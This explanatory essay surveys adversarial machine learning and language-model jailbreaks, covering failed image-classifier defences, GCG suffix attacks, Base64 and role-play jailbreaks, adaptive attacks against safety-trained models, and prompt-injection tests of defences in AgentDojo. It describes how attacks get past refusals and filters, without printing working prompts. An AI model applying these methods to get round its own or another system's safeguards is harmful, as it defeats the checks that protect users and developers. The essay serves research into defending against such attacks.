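# Why adversarial machine learning researchers doubt that language-model jailbreaks can be solved

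## A decade of failed defences for image classifiers, 2013 to 2023

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They first learn to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, and after this stage they will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This works on most plainly worded requests, but much less reliably on requests reworded or disguised to get past it.

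Some of the gloomiest expectations about jailbreaks come from adversarial machine learning, the part of computer security that studies how attackers can make trained models misbehave. Before chatbots, much of the field worked on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers wanted a classifier that would still give the right answer when someone altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice. After ten years and thousands of papers, they had mostly not reached this seemingly modest goal, and their doubts about language models start from that experience.

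### Small changes that flip a label

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two groups that found it independently around 2013. Battista Biggio's group (Biggio is also a co-author of *Lipschitz Thinking*) showed that an attacker could get malicious inputs past a trained classifier. Christian Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input deliberately optimised to make a trained model behave wrongly. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a typical one in a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A good classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after a change that people can hardly see, it labels the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

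In symbols, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets worse, and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The condition under the "max" caps the change to any single colour value at $\varepsilon$. Most work on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories, sets $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, so a colour value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can move only between 112 and 128. But a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, choosing a direction for each.

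Finding the right directions takes nothing exotic. To train a network, a programmer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest, and then moves the weights the other way. To attack it, one keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, and moves the image so that the loss goes up:

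$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(f_\theta(x_i),y))\big)$$

The sign gives each colour value a push up or down, $\alpha$ sets the size of the push, and "Proj" clips any value that exceeds the bound. With $\alpha$ at 2/255, a value that starts at 120 and is always pushed up goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there. Each push has little effect by itself, but all of them raise the loss, so they add up across thousands of values, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. This is why such inputs take little computation to find but, as Brau and colleagues note, rarely occur by chance.

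Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 94% of unaltered test images right. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, to 5% at 2/255, and to zero at 4/255, which is half the usual limit.

An attack like this needs white-box access, which means the attacker can see the model's weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers and has to search by trial and error. Researchers usually test defences under white-box access, because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

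White-box access also makes a defence easy to check, at least in principle. In Carlini's words, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model", since both need the same gradients. By contrast, nobody can run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program to list its bugs, so people have to look for them one at a time.

### How the defences fell

Most defences train the network on adversarial examples, add a separate detector that rejects suspicious images, or clean the image before classifying it, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In 2017, Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten detectors, according to the review of the field in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

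In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences with claims of white-box robustness, all from papers just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence disrupts the gradient an attacker tries to follow without eliminating the adversarial examples.

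If a defence rounds every colour value before classification, most tiny changes to the image disappear in the rounding. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack has no direction to follow and the defence appears highly robust when tested. Athalye and colleagues got round this by running the defence as designed but computing the gradient as if steps like rounding left the image unchanged, which gives a slightly wrong but usable direction. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Under the conditions each defence was meant to withstand, accuracy dropped to 0% for four of them and to 5% and 9% for two more. The partly broken defence kept 55% accuracy, on an easier benchmark of handwritten digits.

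Defences kept failing even after testing improved, which suggests that sloppy testing was not the only problem. The field came to expect adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they are meant to break. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way by their inventors rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then selected thirteen recent defences from the main conferences, covering different ideas, and circumvented them all.

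Almost all the researchers who proposed these defences had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what would have to change for the new one. The successful attacks used only known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. They had refuted the defences' claimed accuracy, but they noted that some of the underlying ideas might still help a little. The researchers who proposed twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

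Breaking these defences did not take long. For *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the attackers recorded every keystroke and needed two and a half hours from opening the code to the final break, which they described as a normal amount of time.

Carlini's favourite example comes from just after this decade. SABRE, a defence that filters noise out of images, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security. On stage, Carlini ran its published code, which classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under the inventors' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. This showed that the attack was changing the images in the wrong direction, since an attack should lower accuracy. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to about 5%.

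The written account, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), is if anything more discouraging, because the minus sign broke the fourth version of the code. Carlini had broken three earlier versions by changing about one line each time, and SABRE's inventors had released a revision after each break. The inventors replied that they had understood "adaptive" to mean choosing the best attack from an existing set, and that they regarded attacks built specifically against SABRE as future work. By the field's definition, they had not done the main test. Carlini concedes that one bad paper proves little about a field, but expert reviewers had accepted this one even though it used the simplest datasets there are.

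Another defence failed after SABRE. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence that combines the votes of many internal classifiers by an unusual rule. The attackers replaced that rule with a plain average, built adversarial examples against the simplified copy, and used them on the original defence, reducing its accuracy to between 20% and 30%.

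By 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues had counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. These are a minority, since the same team found 211 clearly distinct defences with public code, but most of the others have probably never faced a determined attacker, and the failure rate among those that have is strikingly high.

### What survived in part

Two of the nine defences in the 2018 study did not depend on spoiled gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on attacks generated against it during training. As a formula it puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

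$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss on those altered images. In practice, training alternates between a few gradient steps on the image and one on the weights. Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed the better known of the two defences. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it, and they could not invalidate its inventors' claims.

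The weak point of adversarial training is that gradient steps only approximate the inner maximum. The developer trains against the worst change the search found, but a better search may find a worse one, so the method doesn't guarantee robustness. The usual ten-step attack also makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, and a network trained against one kind of change gains much less protection against others.

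Certified defences prove that no change below a stated size can alter the label of a given image, a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. Brau and colleagues describe several methods and their drawbacks. One method uses a solver to seek a proof for the whole network, but for common networks this problem is NP-complete, and exact answers are infeasible at useful sizes. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. A larger majority guarantees the label against larger changes, but the guarantee holds only with high probability, and classifying many copies takes time.

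The third route limits how fast the network's scores can change at all. If the scores never change faster than $L$ times the change in the image (here $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, no longer the loss), then the label is safe within a radius of

$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With $L=1$ and a lead of 0.6, the radius is about 0.42, or 108/255. This radius limits the total length of the change across the image, whereas the standard attack limits the change to each colour value separately. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about two levels, while the standard attack may move each by up to eight. Even this smaller guarantee is hard to achieve. Among the certified networks compared in *LipNeXt* (2026), the best result at that radius without extra training data is 49% of test images, from a 2022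 network that classifies only 72% of unaltered images correctly. The method does not carry over easily to language models. Attention, the central component of the networks they use, has no finite $L$ in its standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no such network with certificates comparable to those for image classifiers.

### The plateau on CIFAR-10

Carlini also showed the talk's audience the best papers, anticipating the objection that anyone can find bad ones to mock. He showed a plot of the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks from 2020. The record rose in a roughly straight line until that year and would have reached around 90% by 2024 if the trend had continued, but it flattened.

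The best accuracy on attacked images was 71% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74% with a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. Amini and colleagues then added a filter to that network and reached 75.28%. Two years later, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey, still lists this as the record on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard. The record-holder classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

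Even 75% may slightly overstate the field's progress. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and its creators meant it to complement adaptive attacks. Amini and colleagues also acknowledge that their filter masks gradients, although on a smaller network most of the gain survived an attack they designed against the filter. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher score, 76.63%, for a network with randomised internal states. They used a different version of AutoAttack, made for randomised defences, and do not treat the two scores as directly comparable.

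Scale alone looks unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their record-setting model used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under attack would be around 90% as well, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the old label no longer fitted. The study was small, but if it is right, a perfect score was never possible, and the record should be judged against human performance, about 15 points higher, rather than against 100%, about 25 points higher. Carlini offers another possible excuse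 for the field, which may have set itself too hard a problem by giving the attacker complete access to the model and letting them alter any pixel.

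## The first optimised attacks on chatbots, 2023 and 2024

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users found ways to jailbreak it. They worked mostly by hand, inventing role-plays and cover stories and sharing the ones that worked. Researchers who had spent years attacking image classifiers had a more systematic method. They used gradients to search for inputs that cause errors. In 2023 they tried this on chatbots, and at first it mostly failed.

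### Weak attacks or robust models

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* The first, GPT-2, was an old model without chat or safety training. The second was a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned to chat but not to refuse anything, and the third was Vicuna, a LLaMA variant whose training also discouraged harmful output. Each attack searched for up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would make the model produce a short toxic phrase. The researchers chose toxic language because a program can check for it using a list of words. ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, but in at most 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded in at most 1% of cases on Vicuna.

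In the slides for a talk on this work, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini gave two possible reasons for the result: "The attack is bad" or "The alignment worked". Many earlier image defences had looked robust only because they were poorly tested, which was a reason to suspect the attacks were at fault.

To find out, the researchers needed problems that were known to have a solution, so they made some by brute force on GPT-2. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded how the model continued. A model nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", for instance, but it may write a closing bracket instead if the earlier text contains an open one. Each rare continuation became a test case, in which the attack had to find a sequence that produced it. The researchers already knew at least one. ARCA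 solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

GPT-2 is easier to attack than a safety-trained model, so attacks that miss most of the known solutions on GPT-2 are a poor test of Vicuna. But the test cases showed only that the attacks were unreliable, not that Vicuna had any harmful inputs to find.

The evidence for that came from multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. These models convert a picture into vectors (lists of numbers) and feed them to a language model alongside the vectors that represent words. Colour values are close to continuous, so Carlini and colleagues could use the standard gradient attack on image classifiers almost unchanged, adjusting the picture until the model began its answer with a chosen harmful phrase. The attack succeeded every time on every multimodal model they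 tried. One of these, Mini GPT-4, contained Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the picture attacks always worked against a language model on which over 90% of the text attacks had failed.

The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would also make safety-trained models produce harmful output, since some inputs already had this effect and the existing text attacks failed to find solutions that existed. This remained a conjecture because the vectors that come from a picture need not match any sequence of words, so text alone might in principle have been safe.

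### A better text attack

The better attack arrived a month later, from a team that again included Carlini and Milad Nasr. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a short suffix, which usually looks like gibberish. The search solves

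$$\min_{s \in \{1,\dots,V\}^k} \; -\log p_\theta(t \mid r, s)$$

Here $r$ is the request, $s$ is a suffix of $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, and $t$ is an opening of a few words in which the model agrees to help. The search looks for the suffix that makes $t$ most likely, without considering the rest of the answer, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Targeting a complete harmful answer would also tie the search to one wording of one answer, whereas many requests can share the same kind of opening.

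This minimization is much harder for text than for images. An attacker can move a colour value from 120 to 122, but can't move a word slightly towards another word. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, the size of Llama-2's, allow some $10^{90}$ combinations. The gradient is still available, but it describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so its predictions are often wrong. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements that might help. It then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

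GCG was nearly the same as an earlier attack called AutoPrompt, except that AutoPrompt considered one position in the suffix at a time and GCG considers all of them. This small change made the attack much more successful. When the task was to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded 3% of the time and GCG 57%. On Vicuna the figures were 25% and 88%.

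GCG could also produce a single suffix for many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests, and it worked on 98% of 100 others with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and added them to requests sent to commercial models whose weights they could not see. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests with which each model complied.

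| Model | Request alone | Best single suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The conjecture had held up against some of the most widely used chatbots of the time. The differences between models are harder to interpret. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it, in Carlini's phrase, "an unintended ChatGPT surrogate". Attacks on images transfer better between a model and a rough copy of it, so OpenAI's models may have looked weaker relative to the others than they were. Claude 2 may have looked stronger than it was, partly because nobody had used a copy of it to develop the attacks and partly because its chat interface seemed to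 filter inputs before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the newer models had resisted more often, and that this trend counted somewhat against the prediction that attackers would keep succeeding.

Zou and colleagues were still pessimistic. On the project's website, they pointed out that similar attacks had been a very difficult problem in computer vision for ten years, and wrote that it was "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched". They thought the nature of deep learning might make such attacks inevitable, a suspicion they based on that history. Their experiments showed that current models were breakable, but not that every future model must be.

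Zou and colleagues noted that even the best image defences saw almost no practical use, because of their trade-offs and narrow coverage. They left open whether adversarial training would do better on language models.

### What safety training leaves uncovered

GCG showed that a search could find jailbreaks, but it did little to explain why so many existed. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation the same month in *Jailbroken*. They tested readable attacks, many of their own design, directly on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and attributed the successes to two weaknesses in how developers train these models.

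"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) names competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that brings refusal into conflict with the other two aims. The GCG attack exploits this conflict by searching for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to help, since in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic agreement.

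The other, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it, so a model acquires abilities in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read it, but its safety training probably included few or no requests written that way. GPT-4 complied with 3% of 32 harmful requests in plain English, and with 34% when an attack used Base64. The requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies had specifically worked on requests of this kind.

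GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its answers were off topic or confused. The more capable GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this attack. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was no safer in general, since the most effective role-play attack worked on 97% of requests to it and 75% of requests to GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling up a model changes its vulnerabilities but does not eliminate them. A larger model has more abilities, and safety training has to cover each of them, but increasing the model's size does not broaden that training. Nor would it resolve competing objectives, which come from what the training rewards. This is an argument against relying on scale alone. Developers can still broaden safety training as abilities grow, and Wei and colleagues thought they would have to, a principle they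 called "safety-capability parity". They applied the same principle to filters, because a filter that cannot decode a message cannot judge whether the message is harmful.

Narrow fixes did not help much either, a pattern image researchers already knew from adversarial training. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4 almost always failed on it. But a combination of other simple techniques succeeded on 84% of the requests. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each model. On 317 further requests that were not used to design the attacks, at least one of the best three attacks succeeded on 96% of them with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

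The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not see what the companies had put into their safety training, so they changed the inputs and inferred the training's gaps from the results. Researchers still use the idea, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) relies on it to explain why techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

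### Attacks fitted to each model

By early 2024 some models withstood most published attacks. Llama-2-Chat and the Claude models had a particularly good reputation for robustness, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had released R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that this robustness depended heavily on which attacks people had tried.

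"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" (2024) used 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer the maximum score. By this measure, its attacks succeeded on every request against Llama-2-Chat in three sizes, Llama-3-Instruct-8B, Google's Gemma-7B, R2D2, several other open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and all the versions of Claude tested, from 2.0 to 3.5 Sonnet. Against GPT-4 Turbo they succeeded on 96%. The attacks combined two simple tools, a hand-written framing of the request and a random search for a suffix. The search kept any change that made a compliant opening more likely. Random search needs no gradients, only the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, and OpenAI's interface disclosed some of these. Anthropic's did not, so the attacks on Claude either reused suffixes found on GPT-4 or used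 an option to write the start of the model's reply, which most other companies did not offer.

No single attack worked well on all the models. The standard framing alone succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and none to GPT-4o. A framing written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests, and adding the search raised that to 100%, so a test that used only the standard framing would have made GPT-4o look much more robust than it was.

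R2D2 is the most telling case for readers who remember the work on images. GCG had succeeded on only 6% of requests in an earlier test, so R2D2's adversarial training had worked as intended. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 12% with the method that broke Llama-2. But R2D2 had learned to refuse inputs in one particular format, a request followed by a suffix. When they arranged the input differently, they succeeded on 90% of requests before running any search.

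They concluded that even a large static test set can seriously overestimate robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had found much the same for image defences in 2020, and a 2025 test of twelve language-model defences started from the same premise. The 100% figures have limits, because the attacker could restart the search several times. On Claude 2.1 it took up to 100 restarts, and the judge sometimes counted harmless answers as successes. A top score from the judge also does not mean the answer would have been of real use to a criminal.

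### How well the attacks transfer today

The gibberish suffixes were built on small open models such as Vicuna, which had only light safety training, and a company can block a known suffix within days. They may therefore seem to be weak evidence about the chatbots that people actually use. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publishing and expected the exact strings to stop working.

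Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) soon found evidence for this doubt. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they repeated the GCG experiments on 13 open models and found that transfer was erratic. Suffixes optimised on the original combinations of models had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Gemma-7B. Both had undergone preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, while Vicuna had only learned to imitate good ones. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also judged answers with a dedicated classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues had mostly looked for refusal phrases, so stricter scoring may explain some of the difference in results.

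Meade and colleagues went further and described the preference-trained models as extremely hard to jailbreak, even when GCG ran on them directly. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, GCG raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. This raised the old question of whether the model was robust or the attack was weak. In the same month, April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate on the same model, suggesting that the attack had been weak.

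Poor transfer is nevertheless an obstacle for attackers, and it has grown. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. They tried GCG text that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on commercial models from 2025. It succeeded in less than 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On larger Qwen models it still worked in 22% to 36% of attempts. Prompt injection is a different task from jailbreaking, so these rates are not exactly comparable with those in the 2023 table, but the difference is large.

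Nobody has fully explained the decline. Safety training has improved, and today's small open models may also resemble the commercial ones less than Vicuna resembled ChatGPT. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) treats as settled that suffixes can transfer, but says researchers lack a detailed understanding of when and why. Using 10,000 suffixes per model, it found that transfer is more common for requests that only weakly trigger a model's internal refusal signal.

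Attackers can now also use language models to write injections. In an attack by Hofer and colleagues, one model writes injections, a second scores them, and the first tries again. The attack needs only black-box access and produces readable text. On Qwen3-4B it succeeded 45% of the time, against 24% for GCG. On GPT-5 it succeeded in under 5% of attempts, but on 30% of the tasks at least one of four independently optimised injections worked. In a side experiment on Qwen3-4B, GCG did about as well with random token replacements as with gradient-guided ones. If that holds more widely, white-box access helps attackers much less with text than it did with images.

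The doubt about small models also never applied to all the early evidence. Wei and colleagues ran readable attacks directly on GPT-4 and Claude, and Andriushchenko and colleagues fitted theirs to the commercial models they targeted. Building one string on a free model and using it everywhere now looks less feasible.

Carlini has sounded a little less pessimistic since 2023. In a guest lecture at Harvard, according to paraphrased notes by the student Ege Cakar, Carlini said the problem seems more tractable for language models than it was for images, where researchers had given the attacker more to work with. Carlini still called it really hard.

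## The argument that jailbreaks are harder than adversarial images, 2024 to 2026

Carlini argued for pessimism in a talk to alignment researchers in Vienna on 21 July 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. According to the organisers' summary, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), the workshop took place just before the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Carlini began with research on adversarial images, where some nine thousand papers had brought very limited progress.

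Image researchers at least had a precise goal, and a program could check whether a defence met it. For a chatbot, the goal might be that it never explains how to build a bomb. Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model has given such instructions and 0 otherwise, and had no answer. An automated attack also needs a score that rises gradually as it gets closer to succeeding, because if every failed attempt scores 0, the search has no basis for choosing what to try next.

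Attackers get round this by optimising for a proxy, such as the compliant opening that GCG targets. But if a search on the proxy finds nothing, another prompt may still work. Attackers also have to search over words, where gradients are a poor guide, as the weak text attacks of 2023 had shown. Carlini therefore expected the history of image defences to repeat itself, but worse, with researchers publishing defences and nobody able to tell which ones worked.

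Many alignment researchers worry less about malicious users than about models that misbehave unprompted. Carlini thought the adversarial view could still help them estimate the worst case, because if someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, it won't happen by chance either. Carlini advised avoiding research problems that contain the adversarial example problem as a special case, saying that researchers who take these on are "going to lose". Getting a model to behave well on every possible input is one of these problems, but getting it to behave well on the inputs it normally meets might not be.

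In the discussion afterwards, Adam Gleave of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, perhaps by a lot. An image can have a million continuous values, while a prompt might have a thousand words with a hundred thousand options for each. That allows $10^{5000}$ prompts, which is far too many to check but far fewer than the roughly $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ images possible with a million colour values at 256 levels each. Carlini was more concerned about testing. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but doubted that anyone in the world could do the same for a language model. So even if a robust chatbot is achievable, researchers might not be able to tell that they had built one.

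### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Carlini developed the argument with Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr in a February 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The version in the ICML 2026 proceedings, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and a separate section on opposing views. Rando and Carlini now list Anthropic as their employer. The three-part argument is unchanged and milder than the new title. The warning in the abstract is only that another decade of work "may be failing" to produce meaningful progress.

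Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are harder to define than adversarial images, partly because of Carlini's point about the word "harmful". Early studies used crude phrase matching to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Researchers now mostly use another language model to judge the answer, but that model has no definition of "harmful" either.

Jailbreak attackers also have no natural limits. With images, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label and so isn't an attack, which is why researchers had to restrict the size of the change. A harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the prompt was, so any input can count as an attack, including role-play, gibberish and very long documents. Attackers who have the weights can also retrain the model. Some cases plainly shouldn't count as attacks, such as when a model repeats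 harmful text the user has just typed, because the user learns nothing new. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

The argument that jailbreaks are harder to solve than adversarial images covers both attack and defence. Gradient search over text is so inefficient that it comes close to random search, and the best attacks often come from human experts. The lack of a strong automatic attack also makes defence harder, because adversarial training, which partly worked on images, needs one to train against. Developers instead train on attacks that people have already found, perturb the model's internal state during training, or put a separate classifier around the model. None of these methods comes with a guarantee like the certificates for image classifiers.

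The argument that jailbreaks are harder to solve is compatible with Carlini's concession that text may be easier to defend, if "harder to solve" describes how difficult the research is more than how vulnerable the model is. A chatbot might have few weak inputs, and researchers would still struggle to find them or to prove that none were left.

Jailbreak defences are also hard to evaluate. Judge models often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, and attackers can fool them. If a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, both will miss the same answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Human judges aren't dependable either, since a layperson can't tell whether bomb instructions would work. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so a test also has to measure how useful the model remains, and a general-purpose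 chatbot has no single task on which to measure this. Companies also change their models without announcement, so a team repeating an experiment may be testing a different system.

Image researchers have a common, if flawed, benchmark in AutoAttack. According to *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, jailbreak research still has no equivalent.

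### The case that jailbreaks are easier

An image classifier must recognize guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole, while a chatbot only has to avoid producing certain content. Rando and colleagues accept that the chatbot's goal is simpler in this respect, but they reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. Some researchers hope to block harmful output by detecting warning signs inside the model, an approach Rando and colleagues compare with the failed detectors for adversarial images.

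Their reply is convincing for harm in general but weaker for narrow subjects. A developer doesn't need an exact definition of harm if it is willing to refuse nearly every question about growing dangerous pathogens, even if this frustrates some biologists. The inventors of the image detectors couldn't block a whole subject in this way, because the detectors had to let almost all ordinary photographs through.

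Jailbreaks may also look harder partly because researchers stopped simplifying the problem. They could have limited the attacker to adding a prefix of fixed length, for example, but chose to study unrestricted attackers. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend small, formal problems like the fixed-prefix version, though they still see value in demonstrating attacks on real systems when the potential harm is clear.

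Rando and colleagues are less willing to accept newer models as proof that the field is advancing. These models may resist typical attacks better, but most can still produce harmful output under attack, and the researchers see barely any improvement in worst-case robustness. They respond to the suggestion that layers of safeguards could make failures rare enough by saying that such systems do protect users, but that their complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly.

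### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which showed that current testing misses many successful attacks. They attacked twelve recent defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

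The team adapted known kinds of attack to each defence. In one, a language model proposes a text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour whatever scored well. In another, an evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the more promising attempts so far, for up to 800 queries. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

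The table shows six of the defences as tested in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model reads messages and uses tools while an attacker tries to slip it instructions. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
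|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

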